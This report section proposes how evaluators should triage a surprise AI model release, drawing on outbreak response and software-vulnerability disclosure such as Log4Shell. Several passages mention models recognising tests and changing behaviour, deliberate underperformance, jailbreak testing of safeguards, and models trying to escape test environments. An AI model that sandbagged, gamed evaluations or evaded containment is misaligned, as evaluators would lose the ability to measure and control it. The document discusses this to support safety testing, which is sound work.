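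Its staff then applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022 (Resolve to Save Lives, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 2022). The table compares these events with the older records, using figures from the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Target | Median in 296 outbreaks, 2017–2019 | Median in the 41 events | Share of the 41 that met the target |
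|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 7 days | 8 days | 6 days | 54% |
| Notify | 1 day | 3 days | 0 days | 71% |
| Respond | 7 days | few data | not given | 49% |

The two sets contain different outbreaks, so the lower medians don't prove that countries became faster. The Alliance calls the target "ambitious yet achievable for most events". That seems optimistic, because fewer than half of the events met the response deadline, so fewer than half met all three deadlines.

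Later country studies looked for the causes of delay. In Liberia, poorly trained health workers and weak links with communities hindered detection, and unreliable phone networks and electronic reporting slowed notification. The response was late because of inadequate resources, poor logistics and slow laboratory reports, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries*. In South Sudan, researchers could not assess any of five animal outbreaks because some dates were missing.

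Finding the start date of even a major outbreak can be difficult. WHO's presumed first Ebola patient in 2026 fell ill on 25 April, ten days before the alert. WHO describes a "four-week detection gap" between that illness and laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gives are 19 days apart. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the first case occurred around 1 April, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). In August, BBC News' *We are chasing Ebola virus* (2026) reported that the outbreak had begun at least three months before the declaration. On all of these estimates, the DRC missed the seven-day detection target, by anywhere from a few days to several months.

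Part of the delay arose because GeneXpert, a widely used automated testing system, does not detect the Bundibugyo virus. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), describes this as a critical detection gap. Samples had to travel from Ituri province to a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa. By the time the authorities announced the outbreak, they knew of 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. That was about five times as many cases as when the far larger West African epidemic was announced in 2014.

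AI evaluators run a similar risk when they rely on familiar tests. A negative GeneXpert result was good evidence against the common Ebola virus but no evidence against Bundibugyo. A model could likewise get ordinary scores on every standard benchmark and still have a dangerous ability that none of them measures.

Once the outbreak was public, the response began quickly, but it soon ran short of resources. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention claimed that pledges fell from $500 million to $290 million in a week, according to Think Global Health. On 21 May, responders were following up only 21% of the people who had been in contact with patients. By the autumn the figure was 79% to 84%, still below the 95% target. A deadline for starting a response therefore needs a later check on whether the work is getting done.

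WHO (2026) now wants every country to be able to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030. This looks very optimistic, given how often countries miss the seven-day target.

The number seven has no special meaning for AI models, which have no incubation period. But it would be useful to record the same four dates after every major release: when the model became available, when evaluators got access, when they had a first result and when they published it. Evaluators could then note what caused each delay. The release date is usually public, so they would not have to reconstruct it as epidemiologists do with the start of an outbreak, but at present the publication date can be unclear, as it was for CAISI's GLM-5.2 report.

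### Research protocols that are ready in advance

During the West African Ebola epidemic, most treatment trials started too late. Raftery and colleagues explain that cases had already fallen sharply, leaving too few patients for clear answers. A trial of the antibody treatment ZMapp stopped before reaching a definitive result, and responders never put a British rapid Ebola test into routine use.

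The International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC) had already begun to prepare for this problem with its Clinical Characterisation Protocol, which sets out the samples and data hospitals should collect from patients with any new disease. A British ethics committee approved the UK version in 2013. Researchers activated it for COVID-19 on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain confirmed its first cases. Their first large report, in May, described 20,133 patients admitted to hospital from 6 February onwards.

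Researchers could use that protocol to describe the disease, but not to show which drugs worked. During the emergency, Oxford researchers designed the RECOVERY trial to do that. They drafted the trial's protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. They announced on 5 June, 87 days after the draft, that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital, and on 16 June, 98 days after the draft, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths.

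RECOVERY was quick because it required little work from busy hospital staff. They entered a few details online, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and the main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days. This allowed the trial to recruit thousands of people. In the final results, 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care. A trial with two equal groups needs roughly 3,700 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so a more elaborate study of a few hundred people would probably have missed it.

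Researchers had more of the work ready for the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The PARTNERS trial tests the antibody MBP134 and the antiviral remdesivir. KNUST, a Ghanaian university, writes that the protocols, partnerships and ethics approvals were not built in a hurry. The University of Oxford's *Patient enrolment begins in PARTNERS trial to identify the first effective* (2026) quotes a description of the trial as established "in record time". Both accounts can be true if the team quickly assembled the trial from parts it had prepared earlier.

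The PARTNERS trial enrolled its first patient on 2 July, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). That was 46 days after WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient nine days after the first draft of its protocol, but 49 days after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. Counted from the WHO declarations, the two trials were about equally fast, even though PARTNERS had to work in a conflict zone. Preparation probably helped, but enrolling the first patient still took more than six weeks.

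The design of PARTNERS is also worth copying. Every patient receives supportive care plus one of two drugs, both or neither, so each patient provides evidence about both drugs. With equal groups and a death rate near 50%, the planned 700 to 1,000 participants would be enough to detect whether either drug lowers that rate by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points. AI evaluators could use the same approach to test two settings, such as the agent software and the token limit, in a single experiment.

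UK AISI and CAISI already settle some of their test plans in advance. RECOVERY suggests that they should also keep the emergency version simple, with one main outcome and many repeats. Repeats are easier for them to get than they were for the Oxford team, since another hundred attempts at a cyber range require money and computing power but no patients. Studies in which people use a model to attempt a dangerous task do need volunteers and ethical approval, so evaluators would gain most from having those protocols approved beforehand.

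### Where the comparison with outbreaks fails

Repeating a test is weaker confirmation for an AI model than for a virus, because a model, unlike a virus, may recognise the test and change its behaviour. A second laboratory running the same test could then get the same misleading result. GeneXpert missed Bundibugyo because of how the test worked, and a laboratory with the right equipment could find the virus in the same blood sample.

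A virus also has no owner who can refuse access. Governments can conceal an outbreak or keep foreign teams out, much as a developer can shut out evaluators, but their control ends when the disease crosses a border. Uganda confirmed a Bundibugyo case the same day the DRC declared its outbreak, and could take its own samples without Congolese permission. Outside evaluators have no such alternative with a closed model, although an open-weight model is more like a virus in this respect.

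AI models also spread differently from diseases. An outbreak usually starts with a few people, and responders can slow it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. A popular AI model may reach millions of users on its first day, and nobody can trace everyone who has downloaded the weights. Illness also leaves evidence in the patient's body, whereas the victim of a cyber attack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether one was involved. Health agencies can therefore learn much by counting cases, but AI evaluators have to find most of a model's dangerous abilities by testing for them.

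## What can be learned from emergency software-vulnerability response?

Software security teams face a problem much like the evaluators'. Someone finds a dangerous flaw in a program that millions of people already use, and defenders have to act before attackers do. The teams have followed a fairly stable routine for this since the late 1980s. In 2026, AI tools began finding flaws fast enough to test that routine under a very heavy load.

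### From the Morris worm to national teams

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, hit about 6,000 computers on the early internet. Two researchers spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities trying to stop it. Twelve days after the worm struck, the US defence research agency DARPA and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute agreed to set up a permanent team, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

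DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) that December. It reasoned that no single organisation could employ experts on every kind of computer and network, so the team would coordinate outside specialists and keep a list of contacts in companies, laboratories and government. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT* (1990) explains that the greatest challenges in an emergency are often communication and coordination, not technical problems. The team still exists as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), and many countries now have national teams. The main US agency for this work is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI testing body CAISI.

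When someone finds a flaw, the usual process is coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker doesn't respond or the flaw affects many products.
2. The maker reproduces the problem and writes a fix.
3. Both sides agree on a publication date and keep the details secret until then, which they call an embargo.
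4. The maker releases the fix with a public notice, and the flaw gets a CVE number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.
5. Users install the fix.

A publication deadline stops the software maker from delaying forever. CERT/CC has traditionally published after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, and Google's Project Zero team has usually allowed 90 days. CERT/CC doesn't take on every report. Its *What is SSVC?* describes a choice between declining a report, tracking it and coordinating a response, with a separate decision on whether to publish.

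### Log4Shell, day by day

Log4j is free software that records what a Java program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other products. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found that attackers could run their own code on a computer by getting Log4j to record certain text. The flaw became known as Log4Shell. The dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation by a US panel of officials and industry experts.

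| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | 0 | The engineer emails the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, and includes a demonstration |
| 29 November | 5 | Log4j's developers begin reviewing a fix in public |
| 6 December | 12 | They label a test version that contains the fix, without a security notice |
| 9 December | 15 | A Chinese security company posts a partly redacted exploit on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear |
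| 10 December | 16 | Apache releases the fix, and CISA tells users to install it |
| 13 December | 19 | CISA opens a guidance website and a public list of affected products |
| 14 December | 20 | Apache fixes a second flaw; the internet company Cloudflare sees 400 attempted attacks per second |
| 17 December | 23 | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |

Apache never sought an embargo because it thought Log4j was too widely used for one to work. Its developers also wrote the fix in public, ten days before attacks began. The company that posted the exploit may have worked it out from the test version of the fix, although the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm this. The Board found no sign that attackers had used the flaw before 9 December.

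The private stage ended in a leak, and the official fix came a day later. After that, the response was fast. CISA issued its notice the same day as the fix and its emergency order a week later.

### What helped and what was slow

Most of the delay came from finding the vulnerable software. Apache had no list of customers, and many companies didn't know that products they had bought contained Log4j. The Board spoke to groups that used software bills of materials, which list a program's components and should have solved this problem, but none had managed to find Log4j with them. The organisations that responded best already had good records of their systems and people trained to act on them. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly 16 years of work for one person.

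Defenders also had too much information to keep up with. Apache released four upgrades in 18 days as researchers found more flaws, and advice came from social media, vendors and several governments at once. Many security teams could not tell attackers from researchers who were scanning the internet to measure the problem. A surprise AI release could easily cause similar confusion if dozens of groups tested the model and published conflicting results in the same week.

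Several recent preparations helped. After a Microsoft Exchange emergency earlier that year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had created a new way of categorising flaws, which it used to decide when to coordinate a national response. Israel's cyber agency combined network scans with a database of the country's systems. CISA had recently set up a partnership with technology companies, and its members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them.

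The Board knew of no major Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted. The fast response may be the reason, but nobody had complete records of successful attacks, so the harm may have gone unrecorded. AI evaluators should expect the same uncertainty. If they warn about a model and little happens, it will be hard to know whether the warning prevented harm or was unnecessary.

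### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In the version that analysts used for Log4Shell, half of the calculation measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

An attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from the victim scores 0.85 each for route, privileges and user action. Complexity scores 0.77 for an easy attack and 0.44 for a hard one, giving exploitability scores of 3.89 and 2.22. If the flaw gives complete control, impact adds 5.87, and the total rounds up to 9.8 for the easy attack and 8.1 for the hard one. Log4Shell received the full 10.0 because the formula adds more when damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software itself.

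This calculation does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how much a particular organisation relies on the software. Microsoft's security updates show how large the gap between severity and exploitation can be. According to figures from the security group Cisco Talos, relayed by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Microsoft published 1,415 advisories in October 2026 and rated 85 flaws critical. Attackers had exploited only one flaw in the whole batch by release day, so they were using at most about 1.2% of the critical flaws.

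A severity rating is therefore a poor forecast of early attacks, but it can still be useful. Attackers may exploit more of these flaws later, and they will never exploit some of the critical ones because defenders fixed them first. A benchmark score for an AI model is similarly limited because it measures capability, not risk.

### The catalogue and the decision tree

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021, five weeks before Log4Shell became public. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies had to fix each one by a set date. They also had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A flaw's presence in the catalogue is much better evidence of real danger than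 a severity score, but CISA can add a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree that leads to an action. In the version that CISA (2022) released, analysts reach one of four decisions based on exploitation, technical impact, automation, the importance of the affected work and public well-being. The decisions range from "Track", which means patching on the normal schedule, to "Act", which means involving the organisation's leaders and patching as soon as possible.

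A new version supports a directive that CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It asks only four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can strangers reach the system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Does the attack give them total control?

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the agency publishes answers to three of these questions for every flaw with a CVE number, so each organisation only has to work out which of its systems are publicly accessible. The table applies the decision tree to Log4Shell, using the deadlines in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

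| System | In the catalogue? | Exposed? | Automatable? | Total control? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web server, 9 December 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Public web server, 10 December 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
| Internal server, 9 December 2021 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Internal server, 10 December 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |

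The tree works well for the public server. It requires a fix within three days even if no one has confirmed an attack, whereas CISA's actual order in 2021 allowed two weeks. For the internal server, 60 days looks dangerously long. Text that an attacker types into a public website can end up in the records of a machine that isn't connected to the internet, where it could trigger Log4Shell. CISA added Log4Shell to the catalogue on 10 December, which would have corrected the mistake within a day, but it might not have listed a less prominent flaw so soon.

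Federal agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is little evidence yet on whether they can. The three-day deadline seems very ambitious. Tenable, a security company that sells tools for this work, cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%.

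### How the system coped in 2026

By 14 November 2026, the year's count of new CVE numbers had reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A slightly different count by the security company VulnCheck had passed 100,000 the day before. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports these figures and writes that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to searching with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the count also grew because more organisations may now issue the numbers.

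It is less clear how much attacks increased. Cisco Talos found that additions to the KEV catalogue rose 37% in a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. VulnCheck thinks the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. The groups count different things, but all found more exploited flaws than before.

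Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks faster, and suggest that the attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program. That would make Apache's ten days of public work on a fix far riskier today. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes now protect open-source projects less, because AI agents can build an exploit from small public clues. He wants projects to release fixes faster. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), the software company Red Hat says that people and trust must still drive the process. The two views are compatible, since people who already trust each other can quickly agree on an early release.

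A Java flaw that its finders named Java4Shell tested the routine on 17 November 2026. The security company Calif had used AI to find it in an hour and built a working exploit in two more, for less than $200, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix, and CISA issued its warning the same day. Calif published an explanation but withheld ready-made attacks on particular products. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two days later attackers were trying to use the flaw, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

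The Java4Shell response went better than the one to Log4Shell because the fix was ready when the news came out. Java4Shell was also harder to exploit. Its severity score was 8.1, and Calif said that each system might need different steps. The decision tree allows 14 days for an exposed system if attackers cannot automate the exploit, and three days if they can. Finding the affected software was still a problem. CISA had to remind organisations to look for copies of Java inside other companies' products, and firms such as Cisco and Siemens were still working out which of their products had the flaw.

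The people who check reports are under more strain than those who publish warnings. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. On 1 February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, after AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws overwhelmed the project. Reports later returned in large numbers and most were good, but better reports take longer to check. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he explains that each report takes hours or days to assess, that several people often report the same flaw, and that few include a fix. Evaluators could face the same problem after a surprise release if thousands of users sent in plausible claims about what the model had done for them.

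Installing fixes has become harder too. Before June 2026, Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month; in October it issued more than ten times as many. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) relays a suggestion that rushed fixes were to blame. It also reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge in flaws has peaked. Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That is plausible for any one model, but a much stronger model might find flaws that earlier ones missed.

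### What AI evaluators could copy

The easiest practice to copy is having a known contact for reports. Apache had a public address for security reports, so the Alibaba engineer's email reached the right people immediately. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness in an unfamiliar company's model may not know whom to contact. CERT/CC or a national AI institute could keep a list of contacts at every developer, including those without a testing agreement, and check it regularly.

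Disclosure deadlines are also useful for model evaluation because publication doesn't depend on the developer's consent. A deadline of 45 or 90 days is far too long for a model that is already public, but the parties can shorten it to days and still let the developer fix a weak filter before publication.

Security researchers have also won some legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. AI testers need similar protection. Governments can also discourage reporting, as the Alibaba case suggests. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days, and media reports said the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for telling it too late. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not verify the reason, but worried that such penalties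 would deter others from reporting flaws to foreign software makers. A Chinese researcher who discovered a dangerous ability in a Chinese model might likewise have to decide whether to risk a penalty by reporting it abroad.

The most useful feature of SSVC is that it ends in an instruction and a date. An evaluator's report could do the same by tying each result to a specific step and deadline, so that people don't have to argue about the response during an emergency. Such rules need testing on past cases because, as the Log4Shell example shows, a simple decision tree can give a bad answer for an unusual flaw.

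### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The comparison is closest when someone finds a way past the safeguards of a closed model. The finder can tell the developer privately, and the developer can repair the filter on its own servers for every user at once. This is easier than fixing Log4j, where thousands of organisations had to install the upgrade themselves.

The analogy with software vulnerabilities is much weaker for the model's abilities. A software maker wants to remove flaws, but a model's skill at finding them may be one of its selling points. A flaw is also easier to confirm than an ability, because one working exploit proves that the flaw exists, while evaluators usually have only an uncertain estimate of how often the model succeeds.

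Nobody can recall or repair model weights that people have already downloaded. Old software has a milder form of this problem. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer because nobody can force their owners to upgrade. Those owners can still protect themselves from the flaw by upgrading, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version.

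Secrecy is harder to justify for an open-weight model than for a software flaw. Keeping a flaw's details private protects users until a fix is ready, but an open-weight model has no fix to wait for, and attackers can discover its abilities for themselves. Evaluators may still have good reason to withhold a working attack or a dangerous laboratory method, or to warn defenders a few days before publishing, but delaying the main finding would mostly leave defenders uninformed.

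If an open-weight model were exceptionally good at finding software flaws, defenders would also have far more to repair, and the work would fall on volunteers and patching teams that were already struggling in 2026. Evaluators could make that work more manageable by identifying which kinds of software the model attacks most successfully.

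## Which tests should come first, and what should trigger more?

Evaluators cannot run every useful test in the first week after a surprise release, so they have to start with triage, a quick sorting that decides which models and risks get deeper testing. It makes sense to begin with tests that are fast, safe to run and helpful for planning the rest.

Developers already test in stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model first goes through automated tests, and the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability are set in advance. The company's safety advisers can then ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses lighter tests for a similar purpose and asks developers to widen or deepen the assessment depending on the results. Both schemes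 suit a developer that can delay its launch, but after a surprise release the model is already in use, so each stage needs a deadline.

### A timetable for the first month

Most of the tests in this timetable are already in use. The deadlines and the limits on reporting are new suggestions, and nobody has tried the whole protocol on a real release. Day one is the first day evaluators can use the model.

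| Time | Tests | What evaluators can report | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Setup check, rough overall score on held-out tasks | Which older models it resembles in general ability | Moderate | Existing tests, new deadline |
| Days 2–3 | Short tests in each dangerous domain | Which domains look worrying | High for a success that someone has checked, low for a failure | Existing tests, new deadline |
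| Days 4–7 | Long agent tasks, safeguard tests | Whether the model completed a whole simulated attack, and whether its safeguards stopped simple misuse | High that an observed ability exists, low on how often it works | Existing tests; a compulsory isolation check first is new |
| Weeks 2–4 | Deeper elicitation, expert studies | How much the model could help an attacker in the domains tested | Moderate, and higher where several methods agree | Existing practice at large institutes and developers |

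This schedule is ambitious. UK AISI and CAISI took seven days to test Kimi K3 and covered only cyber. To cover three domains by day three, separate teams would have to work in parallel, using tests they had already prepared. A smaller group should choose one or two domains and state clearly that it has not tested the others.

If the developer publishes the weights later, evaluators should repeat the day-one check on their own copy. For K3, that would have been on day 12, in the middle of the deeper work.

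### Day one

Evaluators should begin by reproducing a score that the developer has published, since a small setup mistake can distort all later results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from the developer for the mathematics benchmarks. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt, so an evaluator who didn't know about it could easily have underestimated the model.

Evaluators can get the rough overall score from about 20 well-chosen tasks, which in earlier research predicted an agent's full benchmark score to within about four points. Some should be tasks that no current model can solve, because an exceptional model might complete all the others. If the model is available only through the developer's service, evaluators should use private tasks that they are willing to expose to the developer.

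A surprisingly low score is also a reason to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Evaluators should therefore not stop testing the model after one poor result.

By the evening they could report something like "general ability similar to the best models of six months ago; dangerous abilities not yet tested". The second half matters as much as the first, because without it readers may take a modest overall score as a sign of safety.

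### Days two to seven

Short tests come next because they need few tools and help evaluators decide where to spend the rest of the week. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers running part of a benchmark first, then the rest if the early scores come close to a level of concern. The most useful tests already have scores from older models and human experts, as SecureBio's virology test does. If a model outscores every expert on practical laboratory questions, evaluators should prioritize further biology tests.

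Evaluators have to count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses half the questions, or behaves well for a few days in tests for deception, they should report "insufficient evidence". Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, so readers of the transcripts should look for it in every test.

Evaluators would be wise to keep a few hours for experts to explore the model freely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found that most made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. The policies concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking, and a protocol that tests only those categories would also fail to look for unknown risks.

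Long agent tasks can start on day four if the test environment has passed a security check, but they may take longer than expected. In results dated five days after K3's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Claude Fable 5. K3 took many steps, wrote a lot of text and ran slowly on Moonshot's service. Evaluators should time one trial run before deciding how many attempts they can promise by day seven.

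For a closed model, safeguard tests should use the product exactly as customers get it. CAISI first sends plain malicious requests, then adds the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. This is quick and gives a fair estimate of what an unskilled user could achieve, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a patient expert could do.

Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so, as CAISI notes, prompting tests show only a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. A few hours of these tests would be enough, and evaluators could spend the rest of their time testing capability.

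At the end of the week, reports should give raw counts and conditions, such as "completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, with no defenders present." This establishes that K3 can complete the attack at least sometimes, without implying a precise success rate.

### Weeks two to four

The second stage tries to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's Code as expecting developers to match their methods to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. These methods can include more computing power per answer, better agent software, extra tools and further training. A team worried about petty criminals can therefore stop after trying widely available tools, but one worried about governments should also train the model further.

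Expert studies can focus on bottlenecks, the steps that now stop most would-be attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says such an assessment takes developers a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. That fits the timetable, although outsiders usually have less access and will tend to be slower.

Human uplift studies are a poor fit for most releases. They are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure risk across the whole field. After a surprise release, starting one would be reasonable only if the experts believe the model removes a bottleneck. The results would probably arrive after week four.

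Findings from this stage should have an expiry date. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users keep inventing better methods. Evaluators who report that "we found no serious help with biological weapons in three weeks of testing" could also promise to test again in three months, or sooner if someone publishes a much better elicitation method.

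### Can deeper tests wait if a model is below the frontier?

Most new models are weaker than the best existing ones, so studying every one for a month would waste evaluators' time. Relative assessment is meant to prevent this by comparing the new model with an older one already judged acceptable. If the new model is consistently weaker than the older one in the relevant domain, deeper work can wait.

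The Frontier Model Forum sets the condition that either the older model is safe *without* safeguards or the new model has safeguards similar to the older one's.

Kimi K3 shows why the condition matters. It was clearly weaker than the leading US models in both tests by UK AISI / CAISI, scoring 32% on ExploitBench against their 76%. Someone who looked only at the ranking might decide it needed no further attention.

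But the institutes tested the US models without the public versions' system-level safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The ranking therefore compares what the models can do rather than what an attacker can get from them.

Suppose a closed model completes a certain attack 60% of the time when its safeguards don't block it, but they block 95% of attempts. An attacker then succeeds in 3% of attempts. A weaker open-weight model completes the attack only 10% of the time, but nothing blocks it, so it is more than three times as useful to the attacker. The closed model would be more useful if the attacker found a reliable way past its safeguards, which is one reason to test safeguards as well as ability.

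K3 needs a different reference model. The table applies the Forum's rule to three candidates.

| Reference | K3's cyber ability | Can deeper cyber tests wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models in July 2026 | Clearly lower | No, because the public versions have safeguards that K3 lacks |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | Higher | No |
| OpenAI's models up to April 2025 | Almost certainly higher | No |

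The last row comes closest to what the Forum has in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Relative assessment requires this kind of judgement, although here OpenAI was judging its own products. K3 is very unlikely to be below the level of those models. GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2.

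K3 should therefore have gone on to deeper cyber testing, as UK AISI had planned. The comparison does not cover biology, for which evaluators would need separate scores and a separate reference model.

The same question arises in European rules. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires developers to bring in independent evaluators unless they cannot find suitable ones or have shown that the model is comparably safe. If a developer could show comparable safety with capability scores alone, a model with weak safeguards might escape outside testing.

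### A reference that keeps moving

GLM-5.2 is still useful for measuring what K3 added to the tools attackers already had. But being already available doesn't make a model acceptable. Suppose each new open-weight model raises novices' success rate at some dangerous task by three percentage points over the previous one. No single release would look alarming, but ten would raise the success rate by 30 points.

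Stelling and colleagues found a similar weakness in company policies. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards decline across the industry. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a decline, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

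A fixed reference point avoids the problem. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. But almost every strong model now looks worrying by that standard, so it does little to show which release deserves attention this week. A new suggestion is for evaluators to report both comparisons, using the latest downloadable model to set priorities and a fixed year to show how far the total risk has moved.

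### Setting a threshold for escalation

Escalation means moving a model on to the next and more expensive stage of testing. Evaluators can make two mistakes. They may stop too early on a dangerous model, or spend weeks on a harmless one. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, given the results so far, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm. More testing is worthwhile when

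p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for further testing is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. When a model fails a quick test, the probability that it has the dangerous ability will often still be far above that. In the earlier invented example, a failure lowered the probability from 50% to 31%, so evaluators should clearly continue testing.

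The formula assumes that deeper tests would find the danger and that someone could then act on it. If the tests would find only half of the dangers, the threshold rises to about 9%.

Evaluators have a test score and need to choose a cut-off. The next table uses a hypothetical set of 100 releases, 10 of them dangerous, and counts each false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Escalate if the score is above | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models escalated | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
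|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 5 | 45 | 85 | 205 |
| 45% | 2 | 15 | 35 | 55 | 115 |
| 30% | 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 15% | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best cut-off is 45% if a miss counts as a loss of 10 units, 30% if it counts as 20 and 15% if it counts as 50. Nobody knows the true ratio, but writing one down forces people to say how cautious they want to be. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may lean towards testing too many models, since missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test.

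The table also shows how a shortage of staff can lead evaluators to miss dangerous models. With a cut-off of 30%, they would have to study 39 models in depth, of which nine are dangerous and 30 harmless. A team with time for only 15 would have to use the 60% cut-off and would miss three more dangerous models. Some teams may set a high cut-off only because they lack the staff for a lower one, and they should say so.

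No institute has published a calculation like this for real releases, and there are too few known dangerous models to fill in the table with data. Simple triggers, agreed before the release, are more realistic for now. Evaluators could escalate a domain if the model does any of the following:

- It beats the strongest downloadable model in that domain.
- It matches human experts on practical questions.
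- It completes a whole simulated attack, even once.
- Its results are much lower or more erratic than its general ability would suggest.
- It tries to get out of the test environment.

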